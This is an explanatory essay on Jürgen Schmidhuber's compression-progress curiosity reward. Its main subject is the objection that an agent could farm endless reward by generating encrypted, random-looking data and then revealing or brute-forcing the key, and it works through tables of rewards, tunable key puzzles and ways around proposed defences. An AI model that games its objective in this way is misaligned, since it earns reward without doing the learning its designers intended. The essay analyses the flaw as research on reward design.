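# Can an agent rewarded for compression progress earn endless reward from data it makes itself?

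## How the compression-progress reward is calculated

Compression progress measures learning as the number of bits a learner saves when it finds a shorter way to describe data it already holds. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it as a reward for artificial agents. Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to prefer the ones that bring in more reward. In most realistic settings, reward from outside, such as for solving a task or reaching a goal, is rare. A reward that the agent computes from its own learning, called an intrinsic or curiosity reward, can fill the gaps. A persistent objection to Schmidhuber's version is that an agent might make random-looking data, reveal the short rule that generated it, and collect reward forever without studying the world. Whether that works depends on exactly what the reward measures.

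### History, compressor and controller

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) describes an agent that receives an input, performs an action and receives a reward at each time step. It stores all three, and the whole record up to the present is its history. Schmidhuber wants the agent to keep all of it, and estimates that half the storage capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, roughly the rate of a movie.

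Two modules use this record. The compressor stores the history as the shortest program or code it can find, and a learning procedure keeps trying to improve the compressor. The controller learns to choose actions that bring reward.

The code length of some data is the number of bits a given compressor needs to describe them. In practice the compressor is often a predictor, because good predictions allow short codes. Recording an event takes one bit if the predictor gave it a probability of 1/2, ten bits if it gave 1/1,024, and almost none if it gave 99 per cent. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, counts the bits that specify the predictor as well as the bits that record where the history departs from its predictions. If the predictor's own bits were not counted, it could memorise the entire history, make no errors and appear to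 have explained everything.

Data can be compressed no further than their Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs them and then stops, however long it takes to run. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of 10,000 ones in a row. A program can print them with about 13 bits for the number 10,000 and a small fixed amount for the loop. The first 10,000 digits of π are nearly as simple by this measure, although they look like noise. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A search may keep finding shorter programs, but it usually cannot establish that the latest one is the shortest, so practical work uses ordinary compression software such as gzip instead.

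Any agent that someone could build is a bounded agent, meaning that it has too little computing time to find every regularity in its data. Schmidhuber's theory depends on this limitation, because the agent earns its reward when its compressor finds a pattern it had missed. Data can sit in the agent's history for years, looking like noise, before that happens.

### The rule

Write C(compressor, history) for the code length of a history under a given compressor. Schmidhuber's rule is then

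reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, the same history).

His formula allows other ways of comparing the two numbers, and he names subtraction as the most obvious. He insists that both compressors face the same data. If the agent instead compared yesterday's code length for yesterday's history with today's code length for today's, every new observation would count against it, because a longer record normally takes more bits. (An earlier paper, Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), prints the two terms the other way round in one formula. Read with plain subtraction, that version would fine the agent for learning. The 2008 paper has the old compressor first.)

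Suppose the initial compressor takes 50 bits to specify and copies whatever comes in. A sensor then delivers 1,000 bits that alternate between 0 and 1, so the compressor and its copy of the data take 1,050 bits in total. The learning procedure finds a program that prints "01" 500 times and takes 80 bits to specify. The reward is 1,050 − 80, or 970 bits. If another 1,000 alternating bits follow, the new compressor only has to change the count, which adds perhaps one bit, and the agent has no further reward to earn from the pattern.

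In Schmidhuber's design, the compressor runs in rounds alongside the controller. In each round, the system measures the current compressor's performance on the history so far, runs the learning procedure, measures performance again on the same stretch of history, and gives the controller the difference as reward. A round can take many time steps, so the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and the controller has to work out which action that was. Measuring on the full history also takes more computation as the history grows, so the 1990s implementations that Schmidhuber reviews used only parts of it.

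Schmidhuber meant compression progress to explain why scientists look for laws, artists make patterns and children play. On his account, they all seek or create data with a regularity they have not yet learned. His standard example is gravity. Newton's law takes only a short piece of code, and it shortens the description of every falling apple on record. General relativity brought further progress because it compactly accounted for deviations from Newton's law.

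### What a lifetime of reward adds up to

The rule describes a single update. Adding up all the updates gives a formula that says which data pay best over a lifetime.

Let H(t) be the history up to step t and p(t) the compressor after the update at that step. The reward at step t is

r(t) = C(p(t−1), H(t)) − C(p(t), H(t)).

When new data come in, the compressor that the agent has at that moment must encode them as best it can. Call the extra bits the cost on arrival:

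a(t) = C(p(t−1), H(t)) − C(p(t−1), H(t−1)).

Rearranging this gives C(p(t−1), H(t)) = C(p(t−1), H(t−1)) + a(t), and putting that into the formula for the reward gives

r(t) = C(p(t−1), H(t−1)) + a(t) − C(p(t), H(t)).

The code length left over at the end of one step is the code length at the start of the next. In the sum over all steps up to the last one, T, these terms therefore cancel in pairs and only the first and last survive:

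total reward = C(p(0), H(0)) + [a(1) + a(2) + … + a(T)] − C(p(T), H(T)).

Lifetime reward equals the initial code length, plus the total code length that new data adds as it arrives, minus the final code length of the whole history. The formula holds for the alternating bits: 50 + (1,000 + 1) − 81 = 970.

The middle term is also used elsewhere in machine learning. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes prequential coding, a method that encodes each piece of training data with the current model, then trains the model on that piece before moving to the next. The total code length is the sum of the code lengths of all the pieces, each measured before the model trains on it.

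Code length cannot fall below zero, so total reward can never exceed the initial code length plus the code length added by new data as they arrive. An agent that stopped observing could keep earning reward for a while by finding patterns in old data, but it would eventually run out. Schmidhuber mentions two sources of "fun", better compression of known data and the creation of new data to compress, and only the second can last. To earn reward endlessly, an agent needs an endless supply of data that add a lot of code length when they arrive but can later be compressed to much less.

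One drawback is that an agent can earn more reward by learning slowly. If the compressor in the example had learned the pattern after ten alternating bits, the remaining 990 would have taken almost no space to encode when they arrived. The reward would have been tiny, even though the compressor would have ended up with the same knowledge. The reward measures how much shorter the agent's last description of the data is than its first, so an agent that understands the data at once earns little.

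Forgetting and relearning earns no net reward. If the compressor in the example lost the alternation rule, its code length would jump from 81 bits back to 2,050, for a reward of −1,969, and rediscovering the rule would return exactly that amount. If an implementation rewarded improvements but didn't penalise losses, the agent could earn reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) applies the same rule to an ideal learner with unlimited computation. That learner always switches to the model with the shortest total code length, so its rewards are never negative and there are no losses to penalise. A neural network can get worse at compressing during training, so it needs the penalty.

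### Why darkness and noise do not pay

Schmidhuber tests his rule on two kinds of data that he calls boring, and the lifetime formula supports that judgment for both. In the first, an agent with a camera sits in a dark room and sees the same thing at every step. In the second, the agent faces a screen of white noise, so it sees something new at every step and takes in a great deal of information by the classical measure.

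Constant data can't provide endless reward. The agent may earn a little at first, while the compressor learns that nothing changes. After that, each new frame takes almost no bits to encode, so better compression would save almost nothing.

Noise takes many bits to encode when it arrives, and later learning barely reduces that number. Grünwald and Vitányi give the counting argument for this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short programs, so fewer than 1 in 2ᵏ of those strings can have a description more than k bits shorter than the string itself. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million. A million flips of a fair coin will therefore almost certainly take about a million bits to encode, both when they arrive and at any later time. The argument holds for any code that allows exact recovery of the data, however the agent learns.

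Some random sources do yield a little reward at first. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, each flip takes about 0.47 bits to encode once the compressor has learned the bias, down from one bit before. Learning the bias therefore saves about half a bit for every flip already in the history. Later flips are encoded at 0.47 bits from the start, so they yield no further reward. Likewise, a compressor that wrongly predicts a pattern in noise uses extra bits for a time, and the agent is rewarded for saving them when the compressor stops predicting the pattern.

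Schmidhuber wanted to reward the kind of data that lies between these extremes. The figures in the table are illustrative. They are based on a million bits of raw observation in each case and leave out the small initial code length.

| Data | Cost on arrival | Final code length | Total reward | Reward from another million bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (dark room) | a few hundred bits, all at the start | under 100 bits | a few hundred bits | none |
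| Noise (fair coin flips) | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | about zero | none |
| Falling objects, before and after the discovery of a law | 1,000,000 bits | 200,000 bits (the law plus measurement error) | 800,000 bits | none, until a better law turns up |

Noise was a problem for the earliest curious agents. In 1990 Schmidhuber rewarded a controller in proportion to its predictor's errors, on the optimistic assumption that large errors would lead to learning. Such a controller can get stuck wherever errors stay high, which is known as the "Noisy TV" problem (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*). From 1991 Schmidhuber rewarded the predictor's improvement instead. He illustrates the difference with a world of red and blue boxes, where each red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and each blue box holds white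 noise. A controller rewarded for errors is drawn to the blue boxes, while one rewarded for improvement learns to open the next red box.

### Noise with a short description

All of this assumes that data which look like noise are noise, but data with structure can also look like noise to a bounded agent. The digits of π are a mild example. A simple statistical predictor can't predict them, as Schmidhuber notes, but a short program computes them, and that program is easy to look up. Cryptography can produce data whose structure is much harder to find.

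A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random input, called the key or seed, into a long string that no efficient test can tell from random bits. A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Under Finzi and colleagues' definition, such a test can have only a negligible advantage over guessing. It follows that no efficient program can predict the next bit from the earlier ones with more than a negligible advantage. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Their existence depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and modern cryptography also assumes that there are.

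One can build a generator from a cipher, an algorithm that scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can unscramble it. The generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under one key and joins the results. Everything about the procedure except the key can be public. Finzi and colleagues point out that JAX, a widely used software library for machine learning, produces its random numbers in essentially this way.

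The generator's output has two very different code lengths, depending on how much computing time the observer has. With a 256-bit key and a million-bit output, the generator's code plus the key might come to a few thousand bits, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits. This description also runs quickly, which matters for measures that include running time. An agent with unlimited time could find the key by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, because somewhat more than 256 bits of output would almost certainly rule out every wrong key. But Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer restricted to polynomial time needs on average almost the full million bits to encode the output, even if it knows how the generator works. Until such an agent finds the key, it earns as little reward from the output as from coin flips.

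In Schmidhuber's design, the controller may inspect the compressor's current state, but the procedure that improves the compressor uses only the history of inputs, actions and rewards. That history leaves out any number that the controller has kept in its own memory but never acted out or observed. Controllers built from recurrent neural networks can have such a memory, and could easily store a 256-bit number. The controller can then have a description of a few thousand bits for a string that the compressor needs a million bits to encode. The reward formula uses only the compressor's encoding length.

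## Producing random-looking data and then revealing the key

A controller in that position can earn a large reward by showing its compressor the million bits first and the 256-bit number afterwards. Two people pointed this out in 2009. On 3 October, Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference on the future of technology, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised an objection in the question session. Yudkowsky retold the exchange in a 2016 talk at Stanford. *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript of that talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. By his account, he granted that science helps an agent compress what it observes, but said the agent would earn the most reward from a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The agent's long record looks random until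 the device reveals the key, and then the agent can describe the record as a single run of 1s plus the key.

Steve Rayhawk made a similar argument in private correspondence, and Moshe Looks published it in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). Rayhawk's version needs only a pseudorandom generator and a random seed of n bits that the agent has not yet looked at. The generator turns the seed into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, which a bounded agent needs about 2ⁿ bits to store. The agent then looks up the seed and stores that instead, along with the generator's code, whose length doesn't depend on n. If n is 30, the description of the sequence shrinks from about 1.07 billion bits to 30 bits plus the code. The saving grows without limit as n increases. Looks remarks that most people would find such progress very uninteresting.

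There is no known published answer from Schmidhuber. Looks thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussions, so Schmidhuber had probably heard the objection by 2010, but neither Looks nor Yudkowsky reports a reply from him. Schmidhuber's web page on the theory, *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation*, lists videos of the Summit talk but does not address the objection. Khan, who attended, calls the talk "probably my favorite presentation" in *Singularity Summit 2009* but doesn't mention the exchange. In a later interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber discusses machines that create and solve their own problems to learn how the world works, but not problems that teach nothing about it. He may still have answered at the talk itself, for which MIRI's conference archive, *Singularity Summit*, lists an audio recording but no transcript.

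### Two cycles in numbers

Suppose the device draws a random 128-bit key and uses it to encrypt one gigabyte (8 billion bits) of 1s with AES, a widely used public encryption standard. It shows the agent the encrypted data and then the key.

The device uses AES to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, as in the generator described earlier, and flips a bit of the regular stream wherever the AES output has a 1. No two blocks of the result are the same, and without the key no efficient test can distinguish the gigabyte from coin flips. If the device encrypted the 1s directly, every block would come out the same, because AES works on blocks of 128 bits, and the compressor could exploit the repetition.

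Suppose also that the compressor is a predictor, which encodes each bit using only the bits before it, and that a program for AES and the format of the display takes 5,000 bits. The table leaves out the few bits that specify the initial compressor.

| Event | New raw bits | Code length before learning | Code length after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stream arrives | 8,000,000,000 | 8,000,000,000 | 8,000,000,000 | 0 |
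| Device reveals the first key | 128 | 8,000,000,128 | 5,128 | 7,999,995,000 |
| Second stream arrives, under a fresh key | 8,000,000,000 | 8,000,005,128 | 8,000,005,128 | 0 |
| Device reveals the second key | 128 | 8,000,005,256 | 5,256 | 8,000,000,000 |

At each reveal, the learning procedure builds a new predictor that contains the key. This predictor gets all 8 billion bits right, so they compress to almost nothing. The old predictor lacks the key, so it still needs one bit of storage for each bit of the same history. Under Schmidhuber's rule, the reward is the difference between the two compressed sizes.

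The second reward is slightly larger than the first because the agent already has the program for AES. Every later cycle gives the agent the same 8 billion bits of reward and one more 128-bit number, which is useful only for that cycle's stream. This is called farming, which means repeatedly collecting reward from data made for that purpose without learning what the reward was meant to encourage.

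### How close this comes to the maximum

The formula for lifetime reward implies that the agent can never earn more than its initial code length plus the code length of all new data when it arrives. If the compressor can always copy data it cannot shorten, each incoming bit adds at most about one bit of code. Lifetime reward is therefore at most about the number of raw bits the agent takes in, plus the small initial code length.

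(The assumption matters. A predictor that cannot fall back on copying may spend several bits on a single confident mistake, and the agent could then earn more than one bit per raw bit by correcting its mistakes.)

After m cycles with the device, the agent has taken in m × 8,000,000,128 bits and earned a reward of m × 8,000,000,000 − 5,000 bits. The reward is smaller by 128 bits per cycle plus the 5,000 bits for the program. Over 1,000 cycles, it falls 133,000 bits short of a ceiling of about 8 trillion.

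Schmidhuber assumes that a human takes in 100,000 bits per second over a life of 3 billion seconds, or about 95 years, which comes to 300 trillion bits. At that rate, each gigabyte stream would take about 22 hours to arrive, and a lifetime would have room for 37,500 of them. Their keys would add up to 4.8 million bits. An agent that spent its whole life on this would fall short of the highest possible reward by less than one part in 60 million.

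Yudkowsky said the device "was the maximum", and he was right apart from this small gap. Longer streams would narrow the gap further. An agent that used a single key for its whole life would fall short of the maximum by only 128 bits plus the length of the program, but it would have to wait until the end of its life for its reward.

Methods other than encryption could also earn close to the maximum reward. An agent gets that much only if its data take the full number of bits to encode when they arrive and later compress to almost nothing. Encrypting data and then revealing the key meets both conditions by construction. A chaotic simulation would also work if it started from a short number that the compressor learned afterwards and the compressor was too weak to guess the pattern. If a designer banned AES, an agent that was good at collecting reward would look for another source of such data.

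Science has neither property for long. In the earlier example of falling objects, the law did not shorten the encoding of the measurement errors, and because it also held for future observations, those took few bits to encode when they arrived. When knowledge carries over to new data in this way, less reward remains to be earned from compressing them further. The agent therefore earns the most from regularities that hold only once, such as those produced by a fresh random key.

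Schmidhuber explicitly assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future. The device challenges this assumption because the agent ends up with a perfect explanation of every stream it has seen but cannot predict a single bit of the next one.

### Puzzles the agent has to solve

The scheme could also work under a rule that rewards only what the agent works out for itself, because the device can keep the key secret and make it easier to guess. The device draws k bits of the 128-bit key at random and sets the rest to zero. The agent knows this and has to find the k bits by trial and error.

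In each trial, the agent picks a candidate key, decrypts one block and checks whether the result is 128 ones. A wrong key passes this check with probability about 1 in 2¹²⁸, so one block is enough. There are 2ᵏ candidates, so the agent finds the right one after about 2ᵏ⁻¹ trials on average. For k = 40 that is 2³⁹, or about 550 billion. The times below assume 100 million trials a second.

| Random bits in the key | Average number of trials | Average search time |
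|---|---|---|
| 20 | 520 thousand | 5 thousandths of a second |
| 30 | 540 million | 5 seconds |
| 40 | 550 billion | an hour and a half |
| 50 | 560 trillion | 65 days |
| 60 | 580 quadrillion | 180 years |

Each extra random bit doubles the work, so the agent can choose how hard to make the puzzle. Such puzzles fit Schmidhuber's description of interesting data surprisingly well. He wants the controller to look for data that it can't yet compress but can be expected to compress after further learning. A 40-bit puzzle looks like noise for an hour and a half and then becomes compressible.

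The reward doesn't depend on how hard the key is to find. A gigabyte stream earns the agent about 8 billion bits whether the search took 5 seconds or two months. An agent that wants as much reward per day as possible will therefore choose keys just hard enough that the compressor can't find them while the data are coming in. The puzzles also bring the agent slightly closer to the ceiling than the revealed keys did, since 40 bits of each solved stream remain after compression rather than 128.

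So the rule "reward only what the agent found out by its own effort" would still reward solving these puzzles, because the agent really does work to discover the number, even though somebody picked it at random.

### Whether the agent would get bored

A natural reply is that the agent would get bored, since boredom is central to Schmidhuber's theory. After a cycle or two, the agent would know that the device encrypts a run of 1s, and a trick it knows should bring no more reward. The alternating bits in the earlier example stopped bringing reward for the same reason.

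In this case, even an agent that knows the cipher, the message and the length of every stream can't predict the next stream before it has the key, because that would require breaking the cipher. Each new gigabyte therefore takes 8 billion bits to encode when it arrives, however many the agent has already seen.

The controller also has no reason to give up. In Schmidhuber's account, it loses interest in data that will apparently stay incompressible "given the experience so far". But in the agent's experience, every stream from the device shrank to almost nothing once the key appeared. Schmidhuber's 1991 system included a module that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change, so that the controller could avoid noise. A good forecaster of that kind, trained on the device's record, would lead the controller to run another cycle.

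The boredom reply works for one kind of compressor. In the table, the compressor was a predictor that moved through the history in order, so it had to encode each stream before it reached the key. Schmidhuber also allows compressors that "postdict", meaning that they use later data to explain earlier data. Suppose such a compressor learned in the first cycle that the 128 bits after a stream are its key. When the second key arrives, the old compressor can already apply this rule to shrink the second stream. The old and the new compressor then both need 5,256 bits, so the reward is zero. The code length still drops by 8 billion bits, but because of new data, and the reward counts only drops caused by changes in the compressor.

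This is a gap in the simplest version of the exploit, but the agent can easily get around it. Its compressor only has to lack something small when the data come in and learn it later. The puzzles with partly random keys meet this condition. If the system allows less computing time for measuring a code length than the search for the key takes, the old compressor cannot shrink the stream. The learning procedure, which has more time, eventually finds the 40 missing bits and puts them into the new compressor, and the agent earns its 8 billion bits. A compressor that postdicts thus slows the farming to the speed of the search, which the agent sets when it chooses k.

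### Watching noise and tampering with the reward

Farming is easy to confuse with two better-known failures of curious agents.

Rewarding compression progress solves the "Noisy TV" problem because noise never becomes more compressible. An encrypted stream takes as many bits to encode as noise when it arrives, but it has a short description that the agent can get later, when the key is revealed. Seeing such an agent lose interest in white noise therefore doesn't show how it would respond to encrypted data.

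The other failure is reward tampering, or "wireheading", in which the agent changes the reward signal itself. It might overwrite the memory cell that holds the reward, or alter the module that subtracts one code length from the other. A farming agent does none of this. Its history took 8 billion bits to encode and now takes about 5,000, and an auditor who recalculated both numbers would get the same reward. Locking the memory or isolating the reward module would therefore make no difference. Making actual compression the agent's goal, rather than the number in the memory cell, wouldn't help either, because farming produces actual compression.

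The distinction between tampering and farming affects how much blame Schmidhuber's proposal deserves. Tampering is a danger for almost any agent that learns from a reward signal, so it would be unfair to expect a theory of curiosity to solve it. In farming, the agent maximises the quantity Schmidhuber chose, measured the way he chose, so if the result is worthless, that choice is at fault.

### An account of human pleasure and a design for an agent

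Schmidhuber offers compression progress both as an explanation of human curiosity and as a reward to build into machines. The objection affects these two claims differently.

Looks applies Rayhawk's thought experiment to people. If pleasure came from compression progress, people should love watching a screen of gibberish and then reading its key, and they plainly wouldn't. As it stands, this argument is weaker than it seems, because Schmidhuber measures progress by the observer's own compressor, and nobody can run AES in their head. Reading the key doesn't help a human brain compress the gibberish, so the theory also predicts boredom. Schmidhuber's web page includes patterns that seem too hard to understand among the boring ones.

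A fair test needs a code that a person can undo, such as the newspaper puzzle in which each letter of a sentence stands for another. Many people solve one every day, with a new key each time, and don't seem to tire of it, which is roughly what the theory predicts. It is harder for the theory to explain why they prefer working out the solution to looking it up, since both save the same number of bits. A defender could say that solvers also improve their technique, which is additional progress. That may be true, but it would mean that most of the pleasure comes from a tiny part of the saving.

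Looks concludes that people care what the data are about, and adds that timing matters too. Experiments suggest that people and many animals discount future rewards hyperbolically, so a reward r that is t units of time away is worth roughly r/(1 + t) now. Such preferences reverse as a reward comes near. Suppose someone can open an envelope containing the key after receiving 10 billion bits, or wait two more hours and open it after 15 billion. Ten hours before the early opening, that opening is worth 10/11, or about 0.9, and the later one 15/13, or about 1.2, so the person plans to wait. When the earlier time arrives, the values are 10 and 15/3 = 5, so the person opens the envelope. Looks suspects that people most enjoy experiences whose structure stops them from using up the pleasure too soon. A device that provides keys on request has no such structure, so people might soon spoil the fun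 even if they enjoyed it at first.

None of this protects an artificial agent. Its designers can give it a compressor that runs AES in an instant and a controller that discounts the future consistently or, as in the formula on Schmidhuber's web page, adds up reward until the agent's death with no discount at all. Whether people would enjoy the game is then irrelevant, and Yudkowsky's objection was about machines from the start. He uses the story to show how badly people predict what would maximize a goal they have written down. People who imagine an agent pursuing compression think of science and art because they like those options. The agent searches a larger set of options and has no such preference.

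The objection applies only to an agent with certain abilities. Its controller must discover the strategy, which requires connecting the act of building a device with a reward that may arrive a day later. Its compressor must also be able to turn a revealed key into a working decryption program. Schmidhuber's early neural predictors could probably have done neither. An agent of modest ability might therefore explore its surroundings for years, as he intended, and start to use the strategy only after an upgrade. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky warns more generally that tests on a weaker system provide little evidence about a stronger one that has more options.

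How much damage farming does also depends on the agent's other goals. Yudkowsky presents compression progress as Schmidhuber's "one true utility function", the only goal an advanced AI would need. Schmidhuber makes a more modest claim in his 2008 paper, where he writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set by someone else and offers curiosity as a help. On his web page, he combines the reward for external tasks and the reward for curiosity with a weighing function, such as simple addition. Under addition, an agent that gets 1,000 points for a finished task and 8 billion for a decrypted stream will neglect its tasks, unless the designers scale the curiosity reward down by a factor of millions.

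The 2008 paper also describes an arrangement in which curiosity takes over only when the agent sees no way to increase its outside reward. The agent would then produce random-looking data and reveal the key only in its free time. But Schmidhuber proposed the curiosity reward for worlds in which outside rewards are very rare, so the agent would have a lot of free time.

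## Charging for the time a description takes to run

Looks, who published Rayhawk's objection, also considered the most obvious defence against it. Revealing a key shortens the agent's description of a stream only if the agent had no short description before. Whether it had one depends on how running time is counted, because a very short program can take longer to run than the universe has existed. If such programs count as descriptions, revealing the key barely shortens the agent's description.

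### Three descriptions of one stream

Suppose a public generator turns a random key of n bits into a stream of L bits. A compressor could copy the stream or, if it has the key, store that instead. Without the key, it could store a search program containing the first n or so bits of the stream and an instruction to try every key until one reproduces those bits, then print the whole stream generated from that key.

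The stored prefix has to be slightly longer than the key to rule out wrong keys. With 40 extra bits, the risk of a false match is about one in a trillion.

The table leaves out those extra bits and the generator's code, which the search program and the key both need. It is based on the simplifying assumption that the generator takes one step per bit.

| Description | Length in bits | Steps to run |
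|---|---|---|
| Copy of the stream | L | L |
| Search program | n | n × 2ⁿ to find the key, then L to print the stream |
| Key | n | L |

The search program is as short as the key and differs from it only in running time.

### Counting length alone

The simplest measure of a compressor program in Schmidhuber's 2008 paper is its length in bits, however long it runs. By this measure the search program and the key both take about n bits, so Looks concludes that the seed is superfluous and the objection disappears. With a 128-bit key and a gigabyte stream, an agent that already used the search program would save about 40 bits at each reveal instead of 8 billion, because it would save only the extra bits of the prefix.

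The agent might still collect one large reward. If it had copied its first stream and then thought of the search program, it would save nearly 8 billion bits at once, without any key. But the same program works for every later stream. Even a predictor that moves through the history in order would correctly predict every bit after the first 168 of a new stream, so there would be little left to save.

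This measure also removes the reward for real discoveries. An agent that knows only that falling objects obey some short law could store a few measurements and an instruction to try all short programs until one fits them. That description would be hardly longer than the law, so finding the law would earn almost nothing. Looks concedes that counting length alone does not suit the reward, which is meant for agents with too little computing power to try every seed.

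### Adding the logarithm of running time

Schmidhuber's alternative measure does count time:

cost = length of the program + log(number of steps it runs),

with the logarithm to base 2. One bit of length then costs as much as a doubling of the running time. The exchange rate comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin's work on searching through programs. Each additional bit of length doubles the number of candidate programs, so finding a program of l bits that runs for t steps takes roughly 2ˡ × t steps of work, and the logarithm of that is l + log t.

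Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) turns this into an algorithm called FAST, which runs all possible programs in phases. In phase i, it gives each program of length l ≤ i bits a total of 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps. A program of length l that needs t steps therefore finishes in about phase l + log₂ t.

The three descriptions now cost:

- copy: L + log L
- search program: n for the prefix, plus n + log n for the time
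- key: n + log L

An agent that has the search program and then learns the key saves the difference between the last two, which is n + log n − log L bits.

Looks estimates a smaller gain, at most logarithmic in n, because the total falls from about n + log n to about n. By Schmidhuber's formula both totals are n bits too low, because the one for the search program omits the prefix it has to store and the one for the key omits the time it takes to print the stream. In Looks's example the stream has 2ⁿ bits, so log L equals n, the two omissions cancel, and the saving is still log n, or about 5 bits for n = 30.

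But his conclusion doesn't carry over to shorter streams. If the stream is only twice as long as the key, the saving is n − 1 bits. For a 128-bit key and a gigabyte stream, the saving is 128 + 7 − 33, or 102 bits. That is well above logarithmic, though tiny compared with the stream's 8 billion bits.

Looks gives the speed prior as an example of charging for time this way. A prior assigns probabilities to data before anyone has seen them, and Schmidhuber's speed prior gives low probability to data that take long to compute. Its definition differs slightly from the cost formula. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that it in effect counts length twice, so a program costs 2 × length + log time. They propose a variant that counts length once and so matches Schmidhuber's formula. An agent with the search program gains the same amount under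 either version, because the search program and the key are equally long.

The next table gives the costs in bits for a 128-bit key and a stream of 8 billion bits.

| Measure | Copy | Search program | Key | Saved by an agent that had the search program | Saved by an agent that had a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8,000,000,000 | 128 | 128 | 0 | 7,999,999,872 |
| Length + log time | 8,000,000,033 | 263 | 161 | 102 | 7,999,999,872 |
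| 2 × length + log time (speed prior) | 16,000,000,033 | 391 | 289 | 102 | 15,999,999,744 |

Charging for time barely changes either kind of saving. What matters is which description the agent had before it saw the key.

Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on their variant makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that some program computes in polynomial time. An encrypted stream of 1s is such a sequence, so in theory this predictor would, in the long run, get nearly all of it right without being shown the key. But they also prove that no algorithm can compute the variant in polynomial time.

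### An agent that can't run the search

In Schmidhuber's design, the system measures a new compressor by running it on the history. One limited agent he mentions can execute 10 trillion elementary operations per second. Even if that agent could test one key per operation, it would need about a billion billion years to go through 2¹²⁸ keys. The measurement would never finish, so the search program would never replace the copy. When the device revealed the key, the agent would save almost the full 8 billion bits.

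The logarithmic charge is far too small to prevent this. Over a life of 3 billion seconds, the same agent executes 3 × 10²² operations. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 75, so the time charge for any description the agent can finish running is at most about 75 bits. The time charge for using the key is much smaller, and most of it applies to a copy as well. If decrypting the stream takes ten times as many steps as copying it, the difference is about 3 bits.

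A penalty on run time misses the slow part of the work, which is finding the key. Running the generator with the right key is quick. Herrmann and Schmidhuber study a curve that shows the length of the shortest program able to produce some data within r steps, as r increases. They interpret a drop in the curve at r steps as a breakthrough that can be achieved with effort r. For the encrypted gigabyte, the curve drops from 8 billion bits to a few thousand as soon as r is large enough to run the generator once. But an agent without the key would need far more effort to make that breakthrough, because finding the key takes 2¹²⁷ trials on average. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge a related drawback, that existing measures of learning progress assume the computation has already been done.

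If anything, the speed prior favours explaining a gigabyte of apparent noise by a short key and a fast cipher. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber uses the same prior to predict that apparent randomness in physics, such as beta decay, comes from a fast pseudorandom generator that we should try to discover.

If modern cryptography is sound, even a better compressor could not find the key by itself, so the key would still be there to reveal. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (Zimand, 2024) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient source produces data that no efficient algorithm can compress almost optimally on average. Zimand's source is close to the farming device. Half the time it outputs coin flips, and half the time a generator's stream under a random seed. A good compressor would shrink only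 the generator's streams and so distinguish them from coin flips, which a secure generator makes impossible.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, had already proved a similar equivalence for programs with a time limit. One-way functions exist exactly when every efficient algorithm fails, on at least a small share of strings, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints the string within the limit.

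### Accepting a program without running it

Unlike an ordinary observer, an agent that built the device knows that the stream came from this generator under some 128-bit key. It can immediately work out roughly how long the search program would take and that it would print the right stream, apart from a one-in-a-trillion risk of a false match. The compressor could then accept the search program without ever running it.

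Hutter (2000), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm that divides its time between looking for proofs that programs are correct and running the programs it has proved correct. Schmidhuber (2008) suggests maximising curiosity reward with his Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

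Zimand relies on a general method for writing such descriptions, which comes from his earlier work with Bruno Bauwens. Given a good estimate of a string's Kolmogorov complexity, an efficient algorithm can write a program for the string that is almost as short as possible. The builder of the device has a good estimate because it knows the lengths of the key and the generator's code. But the programs this method writes for encrypted streams must be slow to run. If they were fast, anyone could distinguish a stream from noise by writing the program, running it and checking whether the stream came out.

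A bounded agent can therefore hold a short description of its stream before it sees the key. If the system accepted that description, a reveal would be worth about 100 bits under the log-time measure, and the device would stop producing reward. But I would not call the result compression in any useful sense.

 An agent that deleted its copy would need a billion billion years to get its data back.

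The argument also requires that the agent's history show which generator produced the stream and how long the key is. If the controller obtains a sealed device from somewhere else, the history gives the compressor no basis for accepting the search program, and the agent can again earn the full reward.

A Gödel machine that maximised curiosity reward would also have no reason to accept a rewrite that added the search program. It adopts a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected future reward. This one would reduce that reward, because the next stream would take only a few hundred bits to encode on arrival instead of 8 billion, and the agent would lose almost everything it could have earned from compressing that stream.

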